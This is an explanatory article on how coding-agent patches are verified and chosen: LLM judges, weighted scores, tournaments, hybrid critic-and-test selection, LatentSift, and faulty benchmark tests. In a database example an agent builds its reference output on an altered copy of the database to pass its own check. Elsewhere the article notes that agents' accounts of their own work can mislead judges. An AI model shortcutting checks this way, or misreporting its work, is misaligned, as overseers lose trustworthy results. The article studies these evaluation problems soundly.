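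A second experiment is closer to checking a single patch. The judge compared each of 200 patches from one agent, half of them correct, with the official fix, and could again read the hidden tests. Opus 4.5 was right 93.0% of the time when it explored the repository with the template, 87.0% when it explored without the template, and 86.0% when it answered in a single call without exploring. Exploration without the template therefore added almost nothing for Opus. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 91.5%, 84.5% and 80.0%.

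In some of the remaining errors, the agent guessed what an outside library did because its source code wasn't available. In others, the agent found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. Using a template that requires a reason for each conclusion doesn't ensure that the reason is sound.

### Finer scores and head-to-head comparisons

To choose among several attempts, a judge has to score them differently. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

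One method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using only the score the model writes. Suppose a model rates two attempts from 1 to 5. It gives the first a 70% probability of a 5 and 30% of a 4, and the second a 95% probability of a 5 and 5% of a 4. Its written score would be 5 both times, but the weighted averages are 4.70 and 4.95.

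LLM-as-a-Verifier applies this to a 20-level scale. It scores each attempt on three criteria: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure. It repeats each evaluation several times, and the reward R is the average of the expected scores:

R = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) × φ(v_g)

Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, p(v_g) is the probability of score level g for that criterion and repeat, and φ(v_g) is the level's numerical value. With three criteria and eight repeats, R averages 24 expected scores. The system then rescales R to the range 0 to 1.

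The model reads two trajectories at a time and scores both. The difference between their rewards determines how they share a win:

share for attempt i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give shares of 0.55 and 0.45. The attempt with the highest average share across its comparisons is submitted.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attempts, so Kwok and colleagues use a tournament with fewer comparisons. They arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second. This offsets any bias the model has toward one position. They then compare every other attempt only with the leaders, called "pivots". With 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, comparing all pairs took 13,111 comparisons and selected a successful attempt on 67.4% of tasks. Using three pivots took 4,723 comparisons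 and reached 66.2%. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time.

In one comparison, two agents tried to speed up a database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The other gave up waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and used that copy to produce its reference output, but its query failed the hidden test. Over 100 evaluations, a judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, the correct attempt won 69 times and lost 31. On the 20-level scale, it won 77 times and lost 23. Breaking the original ties at random would have given about 56 wins, so the probabilities added useful information, but they also turned some ties into wrong answers.

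The main results used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier:

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Pass@1 | Chosen attempt | Ceiling (Pass@N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3, from three different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5, all from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |

The method achieved about a quarter of the possible gain on SWE-bench Verified and 38% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-bench Pass@1 is an average over Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Opus alone solved 76.8%, and choosing among attempts from all three models solved only seven more of the 500 tasks. The shorter tournament did not affect that result, because a ring of three attempts already includes every pair. On Terminal-Bench, the 3.4-point gain is about three tasks.

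A comparison on SWE-bench Lite is more informative about the method itself. A single attempt solved 23.5% of tasks, a judge that scored attempts one at a time raised this to 29.7%, and an earlier pairwise method called V1 reached 31.0%. LLM-as-a-Verifier reached 33.0% with fewer comparisons than V1.

Results vary more in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026), which used this kind of selection on three benchmarks of short programming problems, with the same model writing and judging five candidates. Compared with submitting the first candidate, selection gained 4.4 points on LiveCodeBench with Gemma 4 but only 0.5 with Qwen3-32B. On MBPP, it lost 0.3 points with Gemma and gained 1.1 with Qwen.

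The method also needs access to the score probabilities, which the public interfaces for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not return. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one evaluation per pair, the combination scored the correct attempt higher 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written scores.

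### What each judge gets to see

The headline figures for these judges range from 54% to 93%, but they measure different things.

| Judge | What it reads | What it lacks | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues: 54.2% | Issue, rubric, one patch | Trajectory, hidden tests, official fix; knows the repository only through the rubric | Tasks solved by the chosen patch |
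| Ugare and Chandra: 88.8% | Two patches, repository, hidden tests | Trajectories, official fix | Correct predictions of whether two patches get the same test results |
| Ugare and Chandra: 93.0% | One patch, official fix, repository, hidden tests | Trajectory | Correct predictions of whether a patch passes |
| Kwok and colleagues: 78.2% | Task, two trajectories | Direct access to the repository, hidden tests, official fix | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |

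The 93% judge can't be used on a new bug report, because it needs the official fix and the hidden tests. It could be useful in training, where both exist and the developer wants to avoid setting up an environment for every repository. But even a perfect version would only reproduce the hidden tests' results, including the wrong ones. Patches with the same test results can still behave differently. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes a system that flagged 109 differences in behaviour among 331 SWE-bench Verified patches that had passed their tests, and running the code confirmed 94 of them.

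A rubric judge never sees the hidden tests, so it can catch faults that they miss. In a sample of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the unmet criteria as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and the other 46% as too prescriptive, redundant or otherwise mistaken. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so the 54% is not an independent check. If that figure is roughly right, a low rubric score on a passing patch is a reason to review the patch again but weak grounds for rejecting it.

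A judge can also read the agent's trajectory, which shows how the agent reached its answer. In the database task, Gemini detected that the agent had produced its reference output on an altered copy, which the final query alone would not have shown. However, as in the earlier SymPy example, the judge also reads the agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares reading trajectories with inspecting the finished work, using five recorded attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the benchmark. Its verifier derives a list of requirements from the task, then runs checks on a reconstruction of the environment that each agent left behind. It was credited with 80 tasks out of a possible 86, while LLM-as-a-Verifier, using the same GPT-5.6 Luna model to read trajectories, was credited with 74.

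That gap probably overstates the benefit of running checks. In this comparison, LLM-as-a-Verifier had to use written scores instead of the probabilities that are its main feature. With probabilities from a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved about 78. The scoring rule also favoured the new verifier, which sorts attempts into a few broad grades and can leave several tied for first. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any attempt tied for first was correct, whereas a developer would have to pick one.

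## How are test results and critic scores combined to choose a patch?

Generated tests leave ties, as does a verifier that sorts attempts into a few grades. If five patches each pass eight of ten tests, the results give no basis for choosing between them. A critic rarely produces a tie, but it may favour an attempt because the agent sounded confident. In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues combined the two signals with a simple rule, which two later systems, DeepSWE and LatentSift, build on.

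### The two scores

The test score is based on tests written by a testing agent, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. The agent receives the issue and the unrepaired code, explores the repository, reads some of the existing tests, runs drafts of its own tests and submits one script of ten. In the script for a SymPy parsing bug, one test runs the parser on `1 < 2` with evaluation turned off, then checks that the result is still a comparison. Each test prints whether the issue is resolved, the bug remains or something else went wrong.

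The team trained this agent on 2,203 test-writing runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the doctoral thesis *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026), the R2E-Gym paper's first author, explains that the team kept flawed runs so that the model would learn to recover from errors. Every prompt includes a sample script for Django, because Django tests must configure settings and create a database before they can check anything. The sample improved the tests for about 2% of tasks.

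For each task, the testing agent runs seven times, which gives up to 70 tests. The system runs these and the repository's regression tests on the candidate patches, and scores each patch as follows:

test score = number of generated tests passed, if no other attempt passes more regression tests

test score = 0, otherwise

The regression filter keeps the attempts that break the fewest old tests, even if every attempt breaks some. One failure more than that minimum reduces an attempt's test score to zero, so a correct fix that deliberately changes old behaviour can lose to a wrong patch that preserves it.

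The critic score uses the YES/NO formula from SWE-Gym. The critic is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that reads the issue, the trajectory and the final patch. Its training set had 5,700 trajectories, half of them correct.

### The hybrid score

The hybrid rule adds the two scores, but only for attempts that the critic ranks in its top n:

hybrid score = critic score + test score, if the critic score is among the n highest

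hybrid score = −∞, otherwise

The rule has no fitted weights. Test scores are whole numbers and critic scores lie between 0 and 1, so among the shortlisted patches, passing one more test outweighs any difference in critic score. The critic is used to choose the shortlist and to break ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

Here is an invented example with five attempts, n = 4 and one script of ten tests.

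| Attempt | Critic score | Tests passed | Regression tests | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 6 | All pass | 6.91 |
| B | 0.84 | 8 | All pass | 8.84 |
| C | 0.80 | 8 | All pass | 8.80 |
| D | 0.35 | 9 | All pass | −∞ |
| E | 0.88 | 9 | One fails | 0.88 |

Selecting by critic score alone would submit A. Selecting by tests alone would discard E for breaking old behaviour and submit D, which passes nine of the generated tests. The hybrid rule first drops D, because four other attempts have higher critic scores. The regression filter then reduces E's test score to zero. B and C each pass eight tests, and the rule chooses B because its critic score is slightly higher.

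Suppose D was the correct patch. The first filter has permanently removed it, so the system would still submit B even if the developer wrote a hundred more tests and D passed them all.

The order of the filters also matters. In the published method, the critic's cut comes first and the regression filter runs only on the shortlist. If the regression filter compared all the attempts, one that the critic had rejected might hold the highest regression score, and every shortlisted patch would get a test score of zero. The project's web page, R2E-Gym's *Procedural Environment Generation and Hybrid Verifiers for Scaling Open-Weights SWE Agents*, gives the reverse order, in which tests eliminate the patches that don't work and the critic ranks the rest. In the example, running the regression filter first would remove E and leave four attempts for the four places on the shortlist, so D would stay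 in and win with 9.35.

Jain's reason for starting with the critic is that a few generated tests are toxic, and a toxic test can do less damage if it ranks only patches that already look plausible. The drawback is that if the critic eliminates a correct patch, the tests can't bring it back.

### Results on 26 attempts

Jain and colleagues tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified, using 26 attempts per task from their 32-billion-parameter agent. Every selector chose from the same attempts.

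| Selector | Solved |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 34.4% |
| Critic alone | 42.8% |
| Regression and generated tests, no critic | 43.7% |
| Critic and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Critic, regression tests and simpler generated tests | 48.8% |
| Critic, regression tests and the agent's tests, no shortlist | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice (Pass@26) | 64.4% |

Choosing patches by tests alone gained 9.3 points over a single attempt, and choosing by the critic alone gained 8.4. Combining them gained 16.6 points, close to the sum, so the tests and the critic must have helped on largely different tasks. The combination achieved 55% of the possible gain, compared with about 30% for either signal alone.

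The hybrid also kept improving as the number of attempts grew. According to Jain, the critic and the tests each levelled off below 44% by about ten attempts, while the hybrid reached 49.4% with 16 and 51.0% with 26. Extra attempts produce more correct patches, but also more wrong ones that a particular verifier rates highly. Fewer of those wrong patches probably get past both the critic and the tests.

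More than half of the hybrid's advantage over the critic alone came from regression tests. Adding them raised the result by 4.5 points from a baseline that the team gives here as 42.9%, and adding generated tests raised it another 3.6. Regression tests already exist, so a developer who has a critic can get the first 4.5 points without having a model write any tests. The critic with only regression tests also outperformed the full set of tests without a critic.

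The simpler generated tests came from the released files of Agentless, whose model writes tests without exploring the repository. They added 1.4 points over the regression tests alone. The testing agent's scripts added another 2.2 points, or 11 tasks out of 500.

The shortlist added the last 1.2 points, or six tasks, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. The R2E-Gym paper doesn't give n. Jain gives it as half the number of attempts, or 13 of 26, but doesn't explain how the team chose it. The ablation only compares keeping half of the attempts with keeping all of them, so it is still unknown whether a shortlist of five or twenty would do better. The answer presumably depends on how good the critic is.

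### DeepSWE

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the same design to a stronger agent. The company and its academic partners, the Agentica team, trained the agent from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, and trained a new critic for it. A single attempt solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and hybrid selection among 16 attempts solved 59.0%. Pass@16 was 71.0%, so hybrid selection achieved 58% of the possible gain, about the same share as in R2E-Gym.

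The tests and the critic each added more than ten points on their own, but the hybrid added 16.8, so their separate gains overlapped by at least three points. In R2E-Gym, the overlap was about one point. This is only weak evidence that tests add less when the critic is stronger, because the two experiments used different agents and numbers of attempts.

Most of the benefit came from the first eight attempts, which brought the hybrid to 57.9%. The next eight added 1.1 points. Together AI also tried raising the agent's context limit in a single attempt from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. This added no more than two points, so running several attempts and selecting one was a much better use of extra computation.

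### Running the procedure again

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, re-ran this kind of selection with 16 new attempts per task from several agents. They describe it as four stages:

1. The critic scores all the attempts and keeps half.
2. Regression tests remove patches that break existing behaviour.
3. Generated tests narrow the field further.
4. The critic's scores from the first stage decide among the survivors.

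DeepSWE's procedure held up, with 59.3% against the 59.0% first reported. R2E-Gym's own procedure reached 46.6%, compared with the 49.4% in the original paper.

The second comparison isn't direct, because Han and colleagues generated one set of tests per task, while the original experiment used seven test-writing runs. The number of runs seems to matter, since Jain and colleagues' result with 16 attempts rose from 47.6% to 49.3% after they added five more test-writing runs. New attempts from the same agent would also vary by chance, so the lower figure doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

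The re-run also allowed different critics to be compared on the same attempts and tests. The first four rows below use the named critic in both the first and last stages. The other rows use it only in the first stage, and the agent's own critic makes the final decision.

| First filter | Solved, DeepSWE's attempts | Solved, R2E-Gym's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE's critic | 59.26% | 49.70% |
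| R2E-Gym's critic | 57.95% | 46.56% |
| Critic trained on matched pairs of attempts | 58.75% | 48.38% |
| AgentPRM, a critic first designed for web agents | 59.76% | 46.56% |
| LatentSift | 60.06% | 47.73% |
| Fewest steps | 58.39% | 47.60% |
| Fewest tokens | 57.24% | 45.65% |

On R2E-Gym's attempts, replacing the original critic with DeepSWE's raised the result by 3.1 points, nearly as much as generated tests had added in the original ablation. The quality of the critic therefore still matters when tests are used. DeepSWE's critic had the advantage of a newer base model, Qwen3-14B, and was the best of the four on these attempts even though its developers had built it for a different agent.

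Han and colleagues also measured how often the first filter discards every correct patch, as happened to D in the example. On DeepSWE's attempts, the critic's top eight included a correct patch on 97.4% of the tasks where one existed. Eight patches chosen at random would have included one on 93.2% of those tasks, because many solvable tasks have several correct attempts.

So the permanent error in the example is uncommon with this agent. If the ceiling was near the 71% that Together AI reported, the first filter lowered it by less than two points. The final result was about ten points below that lowered ceiling. Most of the losses therefore came after that filter, on tasks where the shortlist included a correct patch but the tests or the critic selected a wrong one.

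The first filter is riskier when there are only a few attempts. When the critic kept three of six attempts, they included a correct patch on 94.7% of solvable tasks, compared with 85.9% when three were kept at random.

### What verification costs

With 16 attempts per task, DeepSWE's procedure used an average of about 1,035,000 tokens on verification, compared with about 850,000 on generating the attempts. The critic used roughly 827,000 of the verification tokens because it read all 16 trajectories, at about 52,000 tokens each. Writing tests used the remaining 208,000.

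These figures overstate how much compute verification takes relative to generation. A critic writes only one token per trajectory and, as Shum and colleagues point out, a model can process the whole input in parallel, while the agent has to write its output token by token. DeepSWE's critic is also less than half the size of the agent. But the figures leave out the machine time needed to run the tests, for which the official SWE-bench evaluation allows up to 30 minutes.

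R2E-Gym's trajectories were shorter, so its critic used fewer tokens, about 366,000 per task. Writing a single set of tests took another 233,000, or 39% of the total. Seven sets would take about 1.6 million tokens at the same rate. In the original ablation, generated tests added 3.6 points, so whether they justify the extra tokens depends heavily on how much the developer values a correct patch.

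### Filtering with the agent's hidden states

LatentSift discards half of the attempts so that the critic doesn't have to read all 16 trajectories. It decides which to keep using the agent's hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each token internally. The agent already computes these during each attempt and LatentSift saves them, so this first stage needs no further model calls.

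The method requires a reference collection of hidden states. Han and colleagues saved these during the agent's training from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful trajectories, all from repositories outside the benchmark. They sorted the states into three channels, for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tool output, and averaged the states in each channel within each step.

To score a new attempt, the system takes each step's state and finds the nearest state in the successful collection and the nearest in the unsuccessful one. The difference between the two distances is the step's margin:

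margin = distance to nearest failure − distance to nearest success

A positive margin means that the step looks more like something from a successful run. The system then averages the margins, weighting each step by its number so that later steps count more:

channel score = Σ (t × margin at step t) / Σ t

For an attempt with three steps, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and margins of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, the channel score is (0 × 0.4 + 1 × −0.1 + 2 × 0.3) / 3, or about 0.17. The first margin is multiplied by 0, so it doesn't affect the score, which makes some sense because the agent has barely started at that point.

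Next, the system ranks all attempts at the same task on a scale from 0 to 1 within each channel. Each attempt's score is the lowest of its three ranks, so an attempt with ranks of 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33 scores 0.33. An attempt can score well only if the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it saw all resemble those of successful runs.

That is half of the final score, and the other half comes from a small linear model trained on the same trajectories to predict success from the states for reasoning and tool calls. The system averages the two halves and keeps the top eight of 16 attempts. It then runs regression tests and generated tests as before, and the ordinary critic reads only the attempts that remain, about four per task.

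| Agent | First filter | Solved | Critic tokens per task | All verification tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Own critic | 59.26% | 827,000 | 1,035,000 |
| DeepSWE | LatentSift | 60.06% | 181,000 | 392,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | Own critic | 46.56% | 366,000 | 600,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | LatentSift | 47.73% | 76,000 | 305,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 14B | Own critic | 43.28% | 344,000 | 575,000 |
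| R2E-Gym, 14B | LatentSift | 42.95% | 66,000 | 291,000 |
| CWM, a 32B open model | Retrained DeepSWE critic | 54.21% | 693,000 | 930,000 |
| CWM, a 32B open model | LatentSift | 54.21% | 231,000 | 467,000 |

LatentSift cut verification tokens by 62% for DeepSWE and by about half for the other agents. Accuracy rose for two agents, stayed level for one and fell slightly for another. The largest change was 1.2 points, so the results are stronger evidence of equal accuracy with fewer tokens than of improved accuracy. With four or eight attempts per task, LatentSift scored 0.2 to 0.8 points lower than the original procedure for DeepSWE, CWM and the larger R2E-Gym agent.

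LatentSift still uses fewer tokens than the original procedure when the tokens for generating the attempts are included. For DeepSWE, LatentSift with 16 attempts used about 1.24 million tokens and solved 60.1% of tasks. The original procedure with 12 attempts solved 58.4% and used roughly 1.47 million tokens, an estimate scaled down from its token use with more attempts.

The failed runs in the reference collection were more useful than the successful ones. Using only the distance to failed runs gave 59.9% for DeepSWE and 47.3% for R2E-Gym, almost as good as using both distances. Using only the distance to successful runs gave 58.1% and 44.2%. This may be because there are many ways to solve a task but fewer recognisable ways to go wrong.

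LatentSift requires access to the agent's hidden states, so it cannot be used with commercial models that return only text. The experiments covered only Python projects and at most 16 attempts per task.

### Counting steps instead

Han and colleagues attribute most of the savings to the critic reading fewer trajectories. Any free first filter would reduce cost by about as much, so LatentSift's elaborate scoring is useful only if it picks better attempts than a trivial rule would.

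The team tried two such rules, keeping either the half of the attempts with the fewest steps or the half with the fewest tokens. On R2E-Gym's attempts, the fewest-steps rule led to 47.60% of tasks being solved, compared with 46.56% for R2E-Gym's trained critic in the same position and 47.73% for LatentSift. The fewest-steps rule kept a correct patch on slightly more of the solvable tasks than LatentSift, 92.4% against 92.1%.

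Counting steps beat the critic by one point, or about five tasks, which is too few to establish that it is the better method. But the critic had learned from 5,700 labelled trajectories and read every attempt in full, and it still showed no advantage over a step count as a first filter. One likely explanation is that a stuck agent keeps searching and editing, so long attempts fail more often. The critic may have learned little else that helps in choosing which half of the attempts to discard.

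The critic still made the final choice in the fewest-steps run, so the result doesn't show that a developer could do without one. The result also doesn't hold for every critic. DeepSWE's critic reached 49.70% on the same R2E-Gym attempts, two points ahead of both the step count and LatentSift. On DeepSWE's own attempts, the fewest-steps rule reached 58.39%, behind the critic's 59.26% and LatentSift's 60.06%. The rule kept a correct patch on 95.3% of solvable tasks there, about midway between a random cut and the critic. Anyone who proposes a new first filter should at least compare it with a step count, because how well that count works as a filter varies so much from agent to agent.

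### More tests or more attempts?

A developer with extra compute can use it to generate more attempts with the coding agent or more tests with the testing agent. Jain and colleagues compared the two, starting from 16 attempts and a hybrid score of 47.6%. Five more attempts raised the score to 48.4%, while five more test-writing runs raised it to 49.3%, about twice the gain.

Adding tests helps the selector find more of the correct patches already among the attempts. Generating more attempts can raise the ceiling, which is the share of problems with at least one correct patch, but it also gives the selector more wrong patches to avoid. The ceiling here was in the sixties and the hybrid scored below 50%, so missing correct patches was a larger problem than not generating them. A developer whose selector already finds most of the correct patches would gain more from extra attempts.

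Jain and colleagues add that test-writing runs usually take much less compute than coding runs. However, Han and colleagues logged an average of 244,000 tokens per test-writing run, while a DeepSWE attempt was only about 53,000 tokens long. The two figures were probably counted differently. A testing agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so a log that adds up every call counts the same text many times. Dividing DeepSWE's generation total by 16 gives roughly the length of one trajectory, which suggests that each passage was counted only once. Checking whether extra tests take less compute than extra coding attempts therefore requires counting tokens the same way for both.

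### Do tests still help a stronger critic?

The critics in these hybrids were fairly weak. SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues trained on far more data, beat both DeepSWE's tests and DeepSWE's critic by at least seven points on the same Qwen3-Coder attempts.

That comparison tested DeepSWE's components separately, but DeepSWE uses them together. Combining them would probably not have closed the gap. Even if their separate gains with Qwen3-Coder-Flash had added up fully, the combined score would have been 56.2%, well below SWE-RM's 62.0%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, selecting patches by tests scored barely higher than a single attempt, and selecting them by the critic scored lower.

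The published selection results compare SWE-RM with tests but don't combine the two, so they don't show whether tests would improve SWE-RM's choices. Shum and colleagues did combine them as a training reward, but they used the hidden tests, which a developer choosing a patch doesn't have.

R2E-Gym's rule might not be the right way to combine test results and critic scores. It lets one generated test overrule the critic, which is reasonable when the critic is weak but discards useful information when the critic is accurate. Suppose two shortlisted patches have critic scores of 0.90 and 0.40, and these are accurate probabilities of being correct. If the first patch fails one generated test that the second passes, and their other test results are identical, the rule picks the second patch.

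Whether a test result should override the critic's score depends on the test. Suppose 80% of correct patches and 70% of wrong ones pass, and the test's mistakes are unrelated to the critic's. Before the test, the first patch has a 90% chance of being correct, or odds of 9 to 1. A correct patch is two-thirds as likely to fail as a wrong one (20% versus 30%), so failing lowers the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. Passing raises the second patch's probability of being correct from 40% to 43%. The rule therefore chooses the second patch even though the first is still twice as likely to be correct.

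With a sharper test that 95% of correct patches and only 10% of wrong ones pass, the same results would lower the first patch's probability of being correct to 33% and raise the second's to 86%. The rule would then correctly override the critic.

A selector that weighed the evidence this way would need a critic whose scores are close to true probabilities. SWE-RM comes fairly close, with a calibration error of about 0.05 on these agents. The selector would also need an estimate of how often correct patches pass generated tests and how often wrong ones do.

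## When do tests give the wrong verdict, and can a model detect it?

A test helps a selector only if correct patches pass it more often than wrong ones do. Some tests accept wrong patches (false positives), and some reject correct ones (false negatives).

For example, the Python plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when its `PolyFit` function fitted a curve to two inputs, x and y. The hidden test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values, so it can't catch a patch that fails when only one of them has missing values. An incorrect patch from the agent IBM SWE-1.0 passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which reports this false positive, estimates that weak tests inflate agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 2.3%.

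A task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, produced false negatives. The task was to make one function return its list of accounts in pages. The hidden tests also require paging in a second function, which isn't in the issue description. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 attempts at this task from their training runs, and 30 failed only the test for the second function. Those 30 received no reward, even though they met the requirements in the issue.

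Adding tests might catch the seaborn patch. It wouldn't help the Moto patches, because an existing test already asks for too much.

### Generated tests that can't separate patches

Jain and colleagues measured how well generated tests tell correct patches from wrong ones. For each test, they took the best result achieved by any correct patch and the best achieved by any wrong patch, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

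distinguishing test: best wrong result ≠ best correct result

toxic test: best wrong result > best correct result

Here is an invented example with two correct patches and three wrong ones.

| Test | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Distinguishing? | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | No | No |
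| 5 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Two of the five tests are distinguishing, but one of them, test 5, ranks wrong patches above correct ones. Test 4 would eliminate two wrong patches, but it isn't distinguishing because a single wrong patch that passes disqualifies a test. The measure therefore understates what several tests can do together. If two tests each let through a different wrong patch, the correct patches would still pass the most tests overall.

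The team applied these measures to tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless and their own testing agent, on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or failed even on the official fix because of their own errors. Such tests tend to give every patch the same result, like tests 2 and 3 in the table.

Toxic tests were rare, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small set of problems. With 70 tests, that would be seven toxic ones, each of which can give a wrong patch an extra point under R2E-Gym's hybrid rule.

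These measurements date from early 2025, and test-writing systems have improved since. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for generated tests, removed issues whose bugs a panel of these systems could consistently reproduce. It also runs each set of tests on several correct and incorrect patches, because a test can reproduce the bug and accept the official fix but still reject other correct fixes.

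### Generated checkers that reject every correct patch

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 recent models to write programs that accept or reject solutions to a task. The models saw the task and its environment but none of the solutions used for grading. Of the 222 tasks, 47 came from SWE-bench Verified, with 190 correct patches and 444 wrong ones. The correct patches included the official fixes and variations on them. These are the results for a few of the models on the 47 coding tasks:

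| Model that wrote the checker | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6-astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Average of all 19 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The high scores in the right-hand column can be misleading, because a checker that rejected every solution would score 100%. Many of these checkers did reject every solution. In records for nine of the models, covering all types of task, such checkers accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections. Checkers also failed to accept some correct patches because they crashed or ran out of time.

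For one Django task, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker that rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The task had no such rule, and the official fix edits a file with that name. GPT-6-astra had tested the checker on its own sample solution, but that solution edited a different file, so it never triggered the faulty rule. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. Under three other configurations, the same model wrote checkers for this task that judged all 14 patches correctly.

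The harm done by a checker that rejects every patch depends on how it is used. In selection, the patches all tie and a critic can still choose among them, but in training, the checker would give every attempt a reward of zero.

### Hidden tests that reject correct patches

Hidden tests avoid the worst of these faults because builders check that the official fix passes them. But other correct fixes may still fail. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request for one particular change, so the tests can depend on its details.

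OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 35.5% had tests that enforced particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for functions that the description left out. The audit covered only hard tasks, so these shares don't describe the whole benchmark. One task asked for a change to the Python package Pylint so that its diagram tool would read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. OpenAI explains that many valid patches fail at that import.

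Zhang and colleagues carried out a larger audit of SWE-Gym, in which they ran code to confirm each suspected fault. They started with 2,265 usable tasks and two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The search for false negatives had four steps:

1. Both models read every assertion, meaning each individual check, in the fail-to-pass tests. They flagged any that might reject a patch that does what the issue asks.
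2. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent based on each model wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the official fix in the disputed detail.
3. The agent ran the hidden tests on its witness. The task counted as faulty if the flagged assertion rejected a witness that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. Where the verdict was in doubt, usually because the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated. This happened on 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

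Of the 2,001 tasks that reached this stage, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable patch. Both models upheld the verdict on 963 of them, and only one did on the other 128.

The team tried to repair many of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. In another Moto task, the issue specified an error when a user removes a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also required a particular message. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all eight attempts at the original task, but succeeded seven times once the issue included the message. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the team's standards, and the tasks that couldn't be repaired were removed. The final collection has 1,087 tasks, fewer than half as many as the original SWE-Gym.

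Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions tested something that neither the issue nor the repository settled. Among 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one. The models therefore identified faulty tests far better than chance, but the audit probably also removed some sound tasks. The 12 flags that the researchers did not both confirm all came from tasks that the Qwen model sometimes solved. Both confirmed all eight flags on tasks it never solved.

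A much smaller check found fewer false negatives. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 31 agent patches that had failed the hidden tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues these patches covered.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because human reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, while SWE-Gym had no such screening. The studies also counted different things. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at patches that agents had submitted, and many failing patches are wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for tests that would reject at least one reasonable patch, whether or not any agent had written it.

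### Hidden tests that accept wrong patches

Zhang and colleagues then looked for false positives among 1,854 different patches that passed the hidden tests on a subset of their audited tasks. The two models judged each patch without seeing the tests or the official fix. Claude called 705 patches incorrect and GPT called 1,088 incorrect, but both called only 656 of the same patches incorrect.

For 484 of those 656, a script confirmed the fault by showing that the patch changed behaviour that the official fix left unchanged. Confirmed false positives therefore made up 26.1% of the passing patches. Another 37.3% remained undetermined because at least one of the two models had not called them correct, but no script had confirmed a fault. False positives appeared at every level of difficulty, whereas false negatives were concentrated in tasks that the Qwen model never solved.

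Even the confirmed cases weren't all clear to people. When the two researchers reviewed 15 of them, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

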